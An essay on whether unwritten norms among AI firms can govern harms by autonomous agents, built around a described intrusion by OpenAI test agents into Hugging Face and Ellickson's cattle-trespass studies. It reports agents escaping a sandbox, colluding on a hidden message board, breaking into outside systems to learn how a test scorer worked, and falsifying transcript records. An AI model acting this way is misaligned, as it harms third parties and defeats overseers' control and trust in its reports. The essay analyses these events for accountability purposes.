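# Whether Informal Norms Among AI Firms Can Govern Harms Caused by Autonomous Agents

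## What is being judged: agents, harms and unwritten rules

Informal norms are rules of conduct that the people they concern uphold among themselves, without courts or the state, as neighbours and many trades do. AI companies now have a reason to ask whether they can do the same, because their agents can harm other companies. An AI agent is an AI system that takes many actions on computers by itself to complete a task, and it can damage the computers of a company that has nothing to do with that task. This happened in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

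After a harm like that, the injured company can sue, an official can open an investigation, or the two companies can settle the matter by unwritten rules they both recognise. Settling this way is quick and cheap and avoids further conflict. The injured company, the company that ran the agent, and any official considering stepping in must also decide whether it is good enough.

### Agents and closed tests

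*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses two requests to illustrate the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot asked to draft an email returns text, which a person then sends or throws away. An agent asked to book the cheapest flight to a conference may search several airlines, compare fares, enter the card details and buy the ticket before anyone looks at the result.

The AI model can be the same in both cases. What turns it into an agent, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, is the software that developers put around it, which supplies tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. The model picks a step, the software carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the model picks the next step. The loop runs until the agent finishes or somebody stops it. (Some writers keep a separate term, "agentic AI",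 for several agents that divide up a job between them; the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* draws the line there. For questions of responsibility the distinction matters little, since a single firm may well be running the whole team.)

Developers test agents before releasing them, including for dangerous abilities. To learn whether a model can break into computers, a developer has to let it try, usually in a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the model's actions while limiting what code it can run and whether it can affect anything outside.

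To measure the most a model can do in such tests, a developer must switch off the filters that would stop a customer from hacking with it, because a model that refuses to try reveals nothing about its skill. OpenAI (2026), in its first statement on the July intrusion, gave this reason for running its models without their usual filters. The agent is therefore most dangerous when the developer relies most on the sandbox to contain it, and few sandboxes are perfectly sealed. OpenAI's had no open internet connection, but it let models install software packages through an internal server that was itself connected to the internet.

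### Harm that nobody ordered

An agent may do something nobody told it to do, partly because nobody can write complete instructions. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that lawyers met this problem long before programmers did. If you tell an assistant to send a document by overnight mail without naming a carrier, the law lets the assistant fill the gap with whatever a reasonable person would take you to mean. If you set a limit of $100 and the assistant spends $150, the assistant may owe you the extra $50.

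An AI agent fills gaps in its instructions too, sometimes badly. Yao retells a newspaper report about a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Unlike the human assistant, the agent cannot owe anyone compensation, so whoever suffered the loss bears it unless another person or firm takes it on.

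Another part of the answer is reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way that still earns the score. In the classic case, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle round collecting the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. OpenAI gives a more recent example, in which an agent whose task was to recreate a piece of software found a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface, used it to reach the original, and handed in a copy. Both agents did well by the measure their developers had set, but in ways the developers did not want.

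The damage described so far falls on the agent's own user. Other people are harmed when the shortcut, or the badly filled gap, affects something that belongs to them. Yao describes a volunteer maintainer of a software project who reported, in February 2026, that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, answer comments and write a blog, and had not read the post before it was published. The story rests largely on the victim's report, but it could have happened without any malice from the operator, simply because nobody was supervising the agent. Riedl and Desai observe that computer scientists have given much thought to whether an agent obeys its user but little to the third parties it encounters.

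*Agent-caused harm* is damage to others from an agent's actions that nobody at the firm running it ordered. This definition excludes a firm sending an agent to attack a rival, which is ordinary sabotage. The *responsible firm* is the firm that was running the agent when it caused the harm.

People easily slide from "nobody ordered it" to "nobody is to blame", which is a much stronger claim. In its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI called the models' actions unintended, a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. That may be true. But Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of "rogue" agents draws investigators towards the model's behaviour and away from the managers who made the decisions and the environment they built. This is a fair objection, since people at the firm chose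 the task, switched off the filters, built the sandbox and decided how closely to watch it. According to Yao, a California law known as AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomy as a defence on its own. No such bar applies in a private settlement, where the two sides also negotiate what to call the event, and a firm that gets everyone to say "rogue agent" has already reduced what it will have to pay.

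### Three ways to govern a harm

During a match at the 2014 football World Cup, the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez, who had bitten an opponent before, bit the shoulder of an Italian defender, Giorgio Chiellini. In *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*, Ellickson uses the incident to ask who might have disciplined Suárez, and finds three candidates.

One was the state. Brazilian prosecutors could have charged Suárez with a crime, and Chiellini could have sued him for damages, but neither did. State law consists of rules made by a government and enforced by its courts, prosecutors and regulators, and it binds people who never agreed to it.

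The players could also have punished Suárez themselves by roughing him up in later matches, though Ellickson found no evidence, two years on, that any opponent had retaliated. In baseball, when a pitcher throws close to a batter to drive him back from the plate, the other team commonly responds with a similar pitch. This response enforces an *informal norm*, a rule of conduct upheld by the people it concerns rather than by courts or the state. The victim may enforce such a norm by retaliating, and others may do so by gossiping about the offender or shunning him. Ellickson's best-known example comes from ranchers in rural California, who settle disputes over damage by stray cattle without lawyers.

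Instead, FIFA, the private association that runs the World Cup, took charge. Two days after the bite, its disciplinary committee banned Suárez from football for four months and from Uruguay's next nine matches, and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs. He appealed within FIFA and then to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which belongs to no state. He lost both appeals, the second less than two months after the bite. This is a *private legal system*, a set of written rules, judges and penalties that a trade runs for its own members. The term is familiar from *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein 2001), which describes merchants whose tribunals have issued written opinions and seen their awards promptly obeyed, in a system that dates from the mid-1800s. Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* describes another such system among diamond dealers.

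Informal norms and private legal systems differ greatly for AI firms, though people often call both "self-regulation". A private legal system needs someone to write the rules, judge disputes and collect fines, and members have to sign up before the trouble starts. An informal norm needs none of this, so two firms can turn to one the morning after an incident, but it does need people who feel bound by it. *Norms in Law and Economics* uses the word "norm" only for behaviour that comes with a feeling of obligation. Most people in an office eat lunch at about the same time, but this is a habit because nobody feels obliged to do it. Ellickson tells a norm from a habit or a single generous act by looking for punishment, since he thinks the best evidence that a rule is operating is that people routinely penalise those they catch breaking it. By that standard, one firm's generous treatment of another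 is weak evidence of a norm.

### What a norm has to achieve

People can follow a rule that does little good. An informal norm has to do three things to count as governing the harm that agents cause.

Informal norms have to *prevent harm*. They must lead firms to take more care with their agents, because the firms expect to answer for the damage, and to change their practices after an incident. Payment alone may not achieve this. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* argues that even a large award of damages does not prevent the next incident unless firms change how they test their agents, contain them and warn each other. JAMS sells the mediation that the article recommends, which is a reason for some caution about its argument. Still, the argument applies as much to a friendly private payment as to a court award.

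It has to *compensate the victim*, in money, labour, equipment or some other form, roughly in proportion to the loss. An apology with only token compensation does not qualify.

It also has to *bring the facts to light*. The victim needs to know whose agent did the damage and how, other firms need the details so they can fix the same flaw, and officials need to know whether the public is at risk. This job is the easiest to forget, because two firms can settle to their mutual satisfaction and tell nobody. JAMS itself concedes that a negotiated compromise cannot replace an authoritative public finding, and that a firm explaining its own conduct has a strong incentive to present it favorably.

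The Suárez case shows that a system can do well on one of the three and badly on another. FIFA's system established the facts well, and the arbitrators' ruling is public. It also made a serious attempt at prevention, but it did almost nothing about compensation. Italy got a free kick, because the referee had seen two players fall but not the bite. The published ruling blanks out who received the fine, and Ellickson suspects it may have been FIFA.

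FIFA also had an advantage that AI firms lack, because much of the world was watching. A computer intrusion leaves traces in logs, and the responsible firm often has the best logs. *The Courtesy Regime*, an unsigned essay from 2026, reports that the AI developer Anthropic reviewed some 141,000 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Two of the three had not noticed. Victims who do not know about the harm cannot complain, and no norm about repairing harm will help them until somebody discloses it.

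The law may not compel firms to disclose what happened when they don't volunteer it. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which it defines by their results: death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that only the last could plausibly fit the Hugging Face intrusion. Lawyers could dispute whether stolen passwords and a long clean-up amount to serious harm to property.

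### The question and the tests

One AI firm's agent might damage another AI firm's systems without anyone having ordered it. The question is whether unwritten rules will lead the responsible firm to take care beforehand, make good afterwards and disclose what happened, about as well as a court or a regulator would. The comparison matters because courts are slow and miss things too. Ellickson hypothesizes, with qualifications, that private associations tend to take on the disputes they can handle more efficiently than anyone else. Informal norms can be judged the same way. They need not be perfect, only better than the alternative for the harm in question. The answer can also differ from one measure to the next, since a victim might be paid under a norm while nobody else learns what happened.

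If the damage spreads beyond AI firms, for example to a hosting company's customers or to a stranger whose account the agent used, the same rules may not protect the people harmed. Groups that govern themselves often treat disputes with outsiders separately. Ellickson cites a study of roller derby skaters, who take quarrels over their stage names to the volunteers who keep a private register. The skaters strongly dislike bringing in lawyers against each other, but they see nothing wrong with using trademark law against a film-maker who takes a skater's name.

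Seven tests determine whether a particular harm can be left to informal settlement. They first cover the two firms, because an unwritten rule has little force between parties with no leverage over each other. They then cover the people whom a settlement may leave out or give less than they are due, and finally the problem of novelty.

1. Do the firms deal with each other closely enough for each to reward or punish the other?
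2. Does making good pay the responsible firm better than refusing?
3. Is there a judge whom both sides accept, and a penalty that hurts?
4. Do the parties agree on what the responsible firm owes?
5. Does the harm reach anyone outside the group?
6. Can the weaker side insist on its due?
7. Is this the first harm of its kind, with no earlier settlement to go by?

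## The first case between two AI firms: OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the July intrusion "possibly the first of its kind". If he was right, the two companies had no earlier settlement to copy and had to improvise one, mostly in public. Their posts record what they did almost day by day.

### Two and a half days inside

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of its tasks may have no solution. OpenAI later reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents stuck on them got out of the sandbox and searched the internet for anything that would help them pass. Hugging Face was an obvious place to look because it hosts datasets.

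Accounts of how long the intrusion lasted range from hours to days. Bloomberg's sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), said it lasted a matter of hours. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted five days in his summary of the forensic timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions by the agents. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), puts the first action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about four and a half days later.

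But those four and a half days include the time the agents spent preparing on other people's computers. The same timeline, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, gives "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure". OpenAI's technical report likewise dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 to 13 July. The figure of "hours" probably describes the worst stretch of the intrusion, when the agents went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

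The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* are consistent with this account. About 12,700 of the actions occurred in the last three days, and the peak of 7,677 came on Saturday, 11 July. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI's agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials (passwords and digital keys for other systems) and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read five customer datasets, all of which Hugging Face thought were connected to ExploitGym or a related test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. Its losses therefore came mostly from rebuilding machines, replacing credentials, paying outside specialists and reconstructing what had happened.

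### Finding out whose agents they were

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told users that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion from end to end, but that the company did not know which model powered the agent. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, apologised for the disruption and said it had reported the matter to law enforcement, which The Decoder identifies as the FBI.

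A dispute between neighbours normally starts with establishing who did the harm, or in this case whose agent did it. Hugging Face did not know which firm was responsible and so could not complain to it directly, so it made the incident public. Its report to the FBI concerned an unidentified party and was therefore not a decision to invoke the law against OpenAI.

OpenAI first got in touch as a worried customer. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which follows a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, has this contact on 16 July. The technical report came later and is more detailed, so its date is the safer one.)

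Two days after that contact, on 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to odd behaviour inside the company's network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Through this exchange, OpenAI discovered that it was the firm responsible for the attack.

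OpenAI publicly acknowledged its agents' role on 21 July, one day after making the connection and ten days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. The admission was quick, but it would be stronger evidence of a norm of owning up if Hugging Face had not already held the server name and the matching credentials. OpenAI could have delayed the admission but had little hope of avoiding it. The case cannot show what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, which would have made the choice to disclose much harder.

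### A public request instead of a lawsuit

The first exchanges were friendly. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July described the two companies as partners in dealing with the incident and included a statement from Delangue that Hugging Face was grateful for the collaboration. Nobody at Hugging Face accused OpenAI of intending harm in these exchanges. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's forensic timeline, also said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

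But pressure for details was growing. At a round table on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, saying the company was still investigating. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a public technical report the next day but gave no date for its release.

Delangue made his requests public in a post on X on 25 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wrote that an unprecedented event "deserves an unprecedented response", and that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked for two things. The first was the agents' execution traces, a full record of their tasks and each step they took, for the whole research community to study. The second was $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build defences against such attacks.

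Hugging Face's CEO was asking for a remedy in kind, which repairs a harm with labour, access or equipment instead of money damages. He was not suing, and TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) treats his requests as an alternative to arguing over liability. But he had made the matter public. Once he had named a figure, OpenAI could not decline quietly, and anyone who followed the industry could see whether it met his request.

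OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). The chip maker Nvidia had also just announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a new industry group that included Hugging Face but not OpenAI.

OpenAI did give Hugging Face help with its postmortem and a place in Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets defenders use OpenAI's models for security work. It listed both on 28 July. OpenAI had already announced the place in the programme on 21 July, four days before Delangue published his requests, and was inviting other defenders to apply, so the place was not a partial answer to him.

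The technical report followed on 26 August, along with an independent study of the agents' behaviour. Both quote from the agents' reasoning and messages, but neither includes the complete traces that Delangue had requested. OpenAI's summary, published the same day, describes the company's response to the incident at length but lists no grant of computing power to Hugging Face's community. At the end of August, OpenAI had therefore partly met the request for information and had announced nothing towards the $100 million.

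By then Delangue had also begun calling for mandatory reporting of cyberattacks by AI, a requirement that no informal norm can impose. He did so in a CBS interview on 2 August, which Benzinga's *Hugging Face CEO Calls for Mandatory Disclosure of AI Cyberattacks* (2026) describes. He cited the recent cases in general rather than OpenAI's answer to him, so he may not have given up on a settlement. But his call suggests that he did not expect firms to disclose the next incident out of goodwill.

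### What the postmortems established

OpenAI's technical report is most useful on the weeks before the intrusion. It attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI was already selling. It also lists a series of warnings.

In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. Agents had also used exposed credentials that month to create a repository on Hugging Face, but OpenAI found no link between this and the July intrusion. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal server from which they installed software. The next day responders found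 that agents had gained administrator control of that server. The responders took it offline and closed the routes they knew of. The company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI admitted that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. Perhaps more importantly, it also admitted that it was not monitoring what its agents wrote as they reasoned during these tests, although it already had a system for doing so and used it on much of its other work. OpenAI calculated that the current version of that system, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

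The independent study came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of those agents then joined the attack. Early accounts, including Hugging Face's own, had referred to "the agent" in the singular.

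Wijk and colleagues found that some of the 700 agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI quotes other agents that read the same message board and refused to join, one of them on the ground that the hacking was "clearly unethical".

The investigators also corrected earlier accounts of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents broke in to steal the test answers, and OpenAI said much the same in July. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the right answers by a shortcut, but held back because they believed, based on the published description of ExploitGym, that the scorer would also check how they had reached them. The roughly 700 agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to get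 around.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their findings. The three of them spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to review, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". Their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they assessed, agents had falsified the record in places by making it look as if they had run a different command, though only on a small scale. These limits do not undermine the main findings, which do not depend on any single transcript.

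OpenAI's control over the study is a bigger worry. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates the study covered and could remove any non-public information from the text. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they considered that a harsh report might discourage other firms from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by the substance. Such tact is normal among people who must keep working together, and it is one reason a friendly investigation differs from an inquiry.

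METR and Redwood studied what the agents did, but not the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. This limited scope is the gap that matters most for a settlement. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, and why they let the tests continue, therefore rests largely on OpenAI's word. Hugging Face would need evidence about this to argue that OpenAI had been careless, and Nguyen and colleagues feared that such evidence would be overlooked once everyone was talking about rogue agents.

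### A new kind of harm, or a badly sealed test

OpenAI and Delangue agree that the event was unprecedented, and there are good reasons to think so. Hundreds of agents that should have been isolated divided up the work of an intrusion, with no person directing them, and used software flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Hugging Face's engineers concluded more modestly in their timeline that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Willison, who relayed this remark, notes that a human attacker could have found the same openings, but not so many of them so fast.

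TechSpot reports that some other security researchers saw the incident as an ordinary accident caused by human error, because OpenAI had not properly isolated a test environment. The security writer Bruce Schneier compared it to the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that escaped its creator's control and spread across the early internet in 1988. He asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the American computer intrusion law they had used against the student.

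"Misconfigured" is not quite fair to OpenAI as a description of the escape in May, because correct settings do not protect against a flaw that nobody has discovered. That defence is much weaker for July. By then agents had twice compromised the same software, and responders had found them in control of it three days before they escaped again. Although what the agents did was new, the failure to stop them looks fairly ordinary. Staff did not follow up on alerts, one team did not know what another had seen, and the company had not turned on a monitor it owned.

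The choice between these readings affects what OpenAI owes. If the harm was new, OpenAI can hardly have neglected a precaution that nobody knew it needed, and the sensible response is for the whole industry to study the event and build better defences. If the test was badly sealed, OpenAI carelessly damaged Hugging Face's property, and Hugging Face can ask it to pay for the repairs. Delangue treated the harm as new. This gave him grounds for a very large request, but it also gave OpenAI most of an excuse. His claim became a request to contribute to a common cause, which a firm can refuse without seeming to avoid a debt.

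### How the handling scores

The informal norms did worst on *compensation*. Hugging Face received help with its investigation and access to a programme that was open to other applicants. Neither has a published value, and neither seems proportionate to days of emergency work and the rebuilding of compromised machines. Even the $100 million Delangue wanted would have been an unusual form of compensation, since it was for the community's defences and he did not present it as the cost of Hugging Face's losses. On the evidence to the end of August, Hugging Face got very little by asking, even though it was well known, blameless and publicly supported.

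*Prevention* failed before the incident but went fairly well afterwards. Whatever accountability OpenAI's staff expected, it did not lead them to stop the tests in June or to keep them stopped after the agents had broken out twice. After the incident, the company shut the research model down, paused some of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in tests of its stronger models, and expects responders to the most serious alerts to halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

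Hugging Face's displeasure probably did not bring about these costly changes, so an informal norm probably deserves little credit for them. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and had shut down all work on the research model by 25 July, the day Delangue posted his requests. It also had a strong reason of its own to act. Between 13 and 19 July, its agents had attacked OpenAI's internal network and taken administrator control of one of its research clusters. The company cited the growing abilities of its next model, Astra, as a further reason. A firm whose agents had harmed only others would have had less reason to spend so much.

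The two firms did best on *disclosure*. Within six weeks of OpenAI's admission, the public had detailed accounts from the victim, the responsible firm and outsiders with access to the raw transcripts. OpenAI also reported the flaws its agents had found to the maker of the software, to help protect other users, and said it was notifying the services where agents had used four other accounts. No court would have produced as much by the end of August. But OpenAI decided what to release, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted on the day of publication that it had still not disclosed everything. The public learned a great deal about how 700 agents behaved but little about the people who decided on 27 June to let the run continue.

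## First test: do the firms deal with each other closely enough?

OpenAI and Hugging Face had never settled a harm like the July intrusion, but they already had dealings, since OpenAI kept data with Hugging Face. One case cannot show how well parties must know each other for unwritten rules to work. The best evidence comes from cases in which one person's cattle get loose and eat another person's crops.

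### Coase's rancher and farmer

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, used stray cattle to work out how much it matters whom the law holds liable for damage. He imagined a rancher and a farmer on neighbouring land with no fence between them. The crop sells for $1 a ton, and fencing the farmer's land would cost $9 a year. The damage grows with the herd:

| Steers in the herd | Crop lost each year | Loss added by the last steer |
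|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

Suppose first that the rancher must pay for the damage. A third steer costs him another $3 in ruined crops, so he adds it only if the extra meat is worth more than that $3 plus his other costs. If he wants four steers, he pays for the fence, because it costs $9 and the crop damage would cost him $10.

Now suppose the rancher isn't legally liable for the damage. The third steer costs the farmer $3, so the farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of it. If the rancher keeps the steer, he gives up that payment, which costs him as much as paying $3 in damages. He therefore keeps the same number of steers under either rule. The law determines which of the two ends up richer, but not how much meat and grain they produce.

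This works only if bargaining costs nothing, an assumption that Coase stated and later dropped in the same article. He also pointed out that the two must know who is liable before they can bargain. Applied to real neighbours, the example implies that they will find out their legal rights and negotiate from there. If companies behaved this way, their private settlements would follow the law at a lower cost, and there would be no need to study norms.

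### Seventy-three interviews in Shasta County

*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) tests whether real neighbours behave this way by studying Shasta County, in northern California, where the liability rule kept changing. Since 1945, the county's elected supervisors have had the power to "close the range" in one area at a time. On open range, a rancher generally owes nothing when his cattle wander onto unfenced land. On closed range, he must pay for the damage even if he was careful. The supervisors had closed parts of the county dozens of times, so Ellickson could compare people on either side of a boundary, and the same people before and after a change.

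Ellickson conducted 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners: eleven ranchers, four farmers and thirteen owners of "ranchettes", small rural properties whose owners might keep a few animals as a hobby. Fifty were with people likely to know about disputes over stray animals through their work, including judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials, and a few people counted in both groups. Ellickson asked landowners whether their land lay in open or closed range and who "had the rights" there. He also asked them about hypothetical cases, the strays they had dealt with and why they had not claimed money.

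Ellickson acknowledges that his sample was small, that he did not choose it at random or use a fixed list of questions, and that friendly people were probably more likely to talk to him. He also suspected that a few landowners had changed their accounts of past events to favour themselves. This is a serious problem for a study of neighbourliness, since most people like to think of themselves as good neighbours. He therefore compared different people's accounts of the same quarrel and searched the court records. His firmest evidence, which comes from those records and the court clerks' recollections, indicates that in most years nobody in the county filed a private lawsuit over damage by stray livestock, although every landowner he interviewed had found someone else's animals on their land.

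### How the neighbours settled

The landowners knew one part of the law surprisingly well. Of the 25 Ellickson asked, 21 correctly said which kind of range they lived on, though a bitter local fight over a closure six months earlier had made them unusually alert. They knew the rest only roughly. They believed that a rancher must always pay for damage his cattle do on closed range and never on open range. But even on open range, he must pay if he deliberately drives his cattle onto a neighbour's land, or if they break through a fence that meets the legal standard.

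Lawyers and insurance adjusters did worse. They tended to assume that a rancher on closed range owes damages only if he was negligent, and one adjuster thought the whole county was closed range.

These mistakes rarely mattered, because hardly anyone used the law to decide who owed what. Nearly everyone believed that an owner is responsible for his animals, whatever type of range they strayed onto. One man compared free grazing to sitting down uninvited at a neighbour's dinner. Another, whom Ellickson calls Kevin O'Hara, had to persuade his neighbour to accept money for a corn crop that O'Hara's cattle had destroyed. O'Hara said he felt responsible, and that the type of range had nothing to do with it.

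People were also supposed to put up with small losses. A victim telephones the owner, who fetches the animal and apologises. Neither treats the call as a complaint, since the owner is glad to learn where a valuable animal is. Often they agree to leave the stray in the victim's herd until the next round-up, which may be months away. By then it may have eaten $100 worth of feed, yet the largest ranchers Ellickson interviewed said they had never charged or paid for such feed.

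This forbearance had limits, because neighbours kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. They dealt with each other over water, fence repairs, controlled burns and the volunteer fire department, and expected to keep doing so for years. A favour over water could therefore settle a debt for eaten grass. When a rancher called Frank Ellis let his cattle eat six or seven tons of Larry Brennan's hay, worth $300 to $500, Ellis invited Brennan to replace it with hay from his barn. Brennan refused, partly because he blamed himself for leaving the hay unfenced, and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt, which he thought would give him some hold over Ellis in future.

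Owners who did make up for damage preferred to do it in kind. If your goat eats your neighbour's tomatoes, you help replant them, because paying cash would seem cold. Owners sometimes had a more self-interested reason to avoid money, and the norm that held them responsible for their animals also helped them keep payments down. Decades earlier, a cattleman just south of the county had agreed to pay damages, and other cattlemen rebuked him for setting a bad precedent.

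Neighbours who let their accounts run too far out of balance faced a *sanction ladder*, a series of escalating responses from the harmed party. Ellickson lists four rungs: self-help, a complaint to county officials, an informal claim for money, and a lawsuit. Self-help starts with gossip. If that fails, the victim may drive the cattle somewhere very inconvenient for their owner or threaten to shoot the animals. Six landowners readily told Ellickson they had made such threats, and he learned of two people who had carried them out, although killing a trespassing animal is a crime in California.

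Few people went as far as making a claim. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the county's ranchers could not remember one rancher claiming for trespass damage in twenty years. Around the area he studied most closely, Ellickson found only two cases in which the victim had turned to a lawyer, and both victims had first asked the owner to put things right, without success.

One of those two cases involved Ellis, who did not care about gossip. His neighbours reported him to the Cattlemen's Association, hoping he would care what other large ranchers thought, but he did not. The association's president explained that Ellis had not been in the county very long, though he had been there about a decade. Doug Heinz, a ranchette owner, then sued Ellis for $750. Ellis countersued for $11,500, partly over two cows he accused Heinz of shooting. They settled for $400, which Ellis's insurer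 paid. A county supervisor had more success by telling Ellis that he would support closing the range unless Ellis built three miles of fence. Ellis eventually fenced part of his land.

Ellickson concluded that Coase had predicted the right result for the wrong reason. Changing the liability rule had no visible effect on fences or on how people settled. Coase expected people to bargain easily from their legal rights, but Ellickson found that the law was expensive to learn and use, and that people had a cheaper way of getting along.

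### The close-knit hypothesis and its critics

Ellickson turned these findings into a general claim in his 1991 book *Order Without Law*. He argued that members of a close-knit group develop norms that serve their collective welfare. A *close-knit group* is one whose members deal with each other repeatedly, know how each behaves, and can each reward or punish the others. In *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of the book, Yngvesson quotes a further condition, that the group has basic rules, usually from outside, which protect enough rights for members to have something to trade, such as ownership of a field.

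Druzin (2016), in *Social Norms as a Substitute for Law*, offers a more practical measure. He suggests that policymakers look at how intensely the same parties deal with each other, and reduce regulation where those dealings are intense.

Yngvesson, an anthropologist, doubts that Shasta County was close-knit by Ellickson's own definition. Ranchette owners were mostly newcomers with few allies, while the ranchers had known the county's officials for years. The group's membership is also unclear, since Ellickson seems at times to include even motorists who hit stray cattle on the highway. Yngvesson argues that people who put up with their losses may have had little choice, because a lawsuit costs money and courts tend to treat neighbours' quarrels as a nuisance. She thinks Ellis and Heinz were fighting over what the rules should be, and that Ellickson was too quick to dismiss them as misfits.

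The evidence partly answers her. About half of the landowners whom Ellickson quotes on why they never sued had property on closed range, where the law clearly favored the victim, so a lack of legal rights cannot explain their restraint. The cost of suing could still explain some of it. Her point about power is harder to answer. Ellickson allows for "feedback loops" between law and norms, but a threat to change the law is what finally got Ellis to build a fence, so the norm relied on the state at least at the edges of the group.

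Another objection is that even a close-knit group may not have good norms. Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, argues that such groups often miss some of the gains from cooperation because some members know more than others, members act strategically, or the group clings to a moral tradition that no longer suits it. Norms also change slowly because many people have to start reacting differently, whereas a legislature needs only a few people who meet regularly to agree. Posner thinks courts and legislatures will often do better and can repair some of the damage.

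Posner himself gives part of the reply when he notes that everyone a norm governs helps to make it, simply by approving or disapproving, which is not true of a statute. Ellickson's 1986 article had also already limited the claim. It expected norms to maximise the members' wealth only in the absence of certain "social imperfections", and unequal information could well count as one. But this qualification weakens the hypothesis, because a defender can blame any bad norm on an imperfection. The rebuke to the cattleman who paid damages looks like the sort of norm Posner had in mind, because it suited people who owned many cattle and probably left some victims undercompensated.

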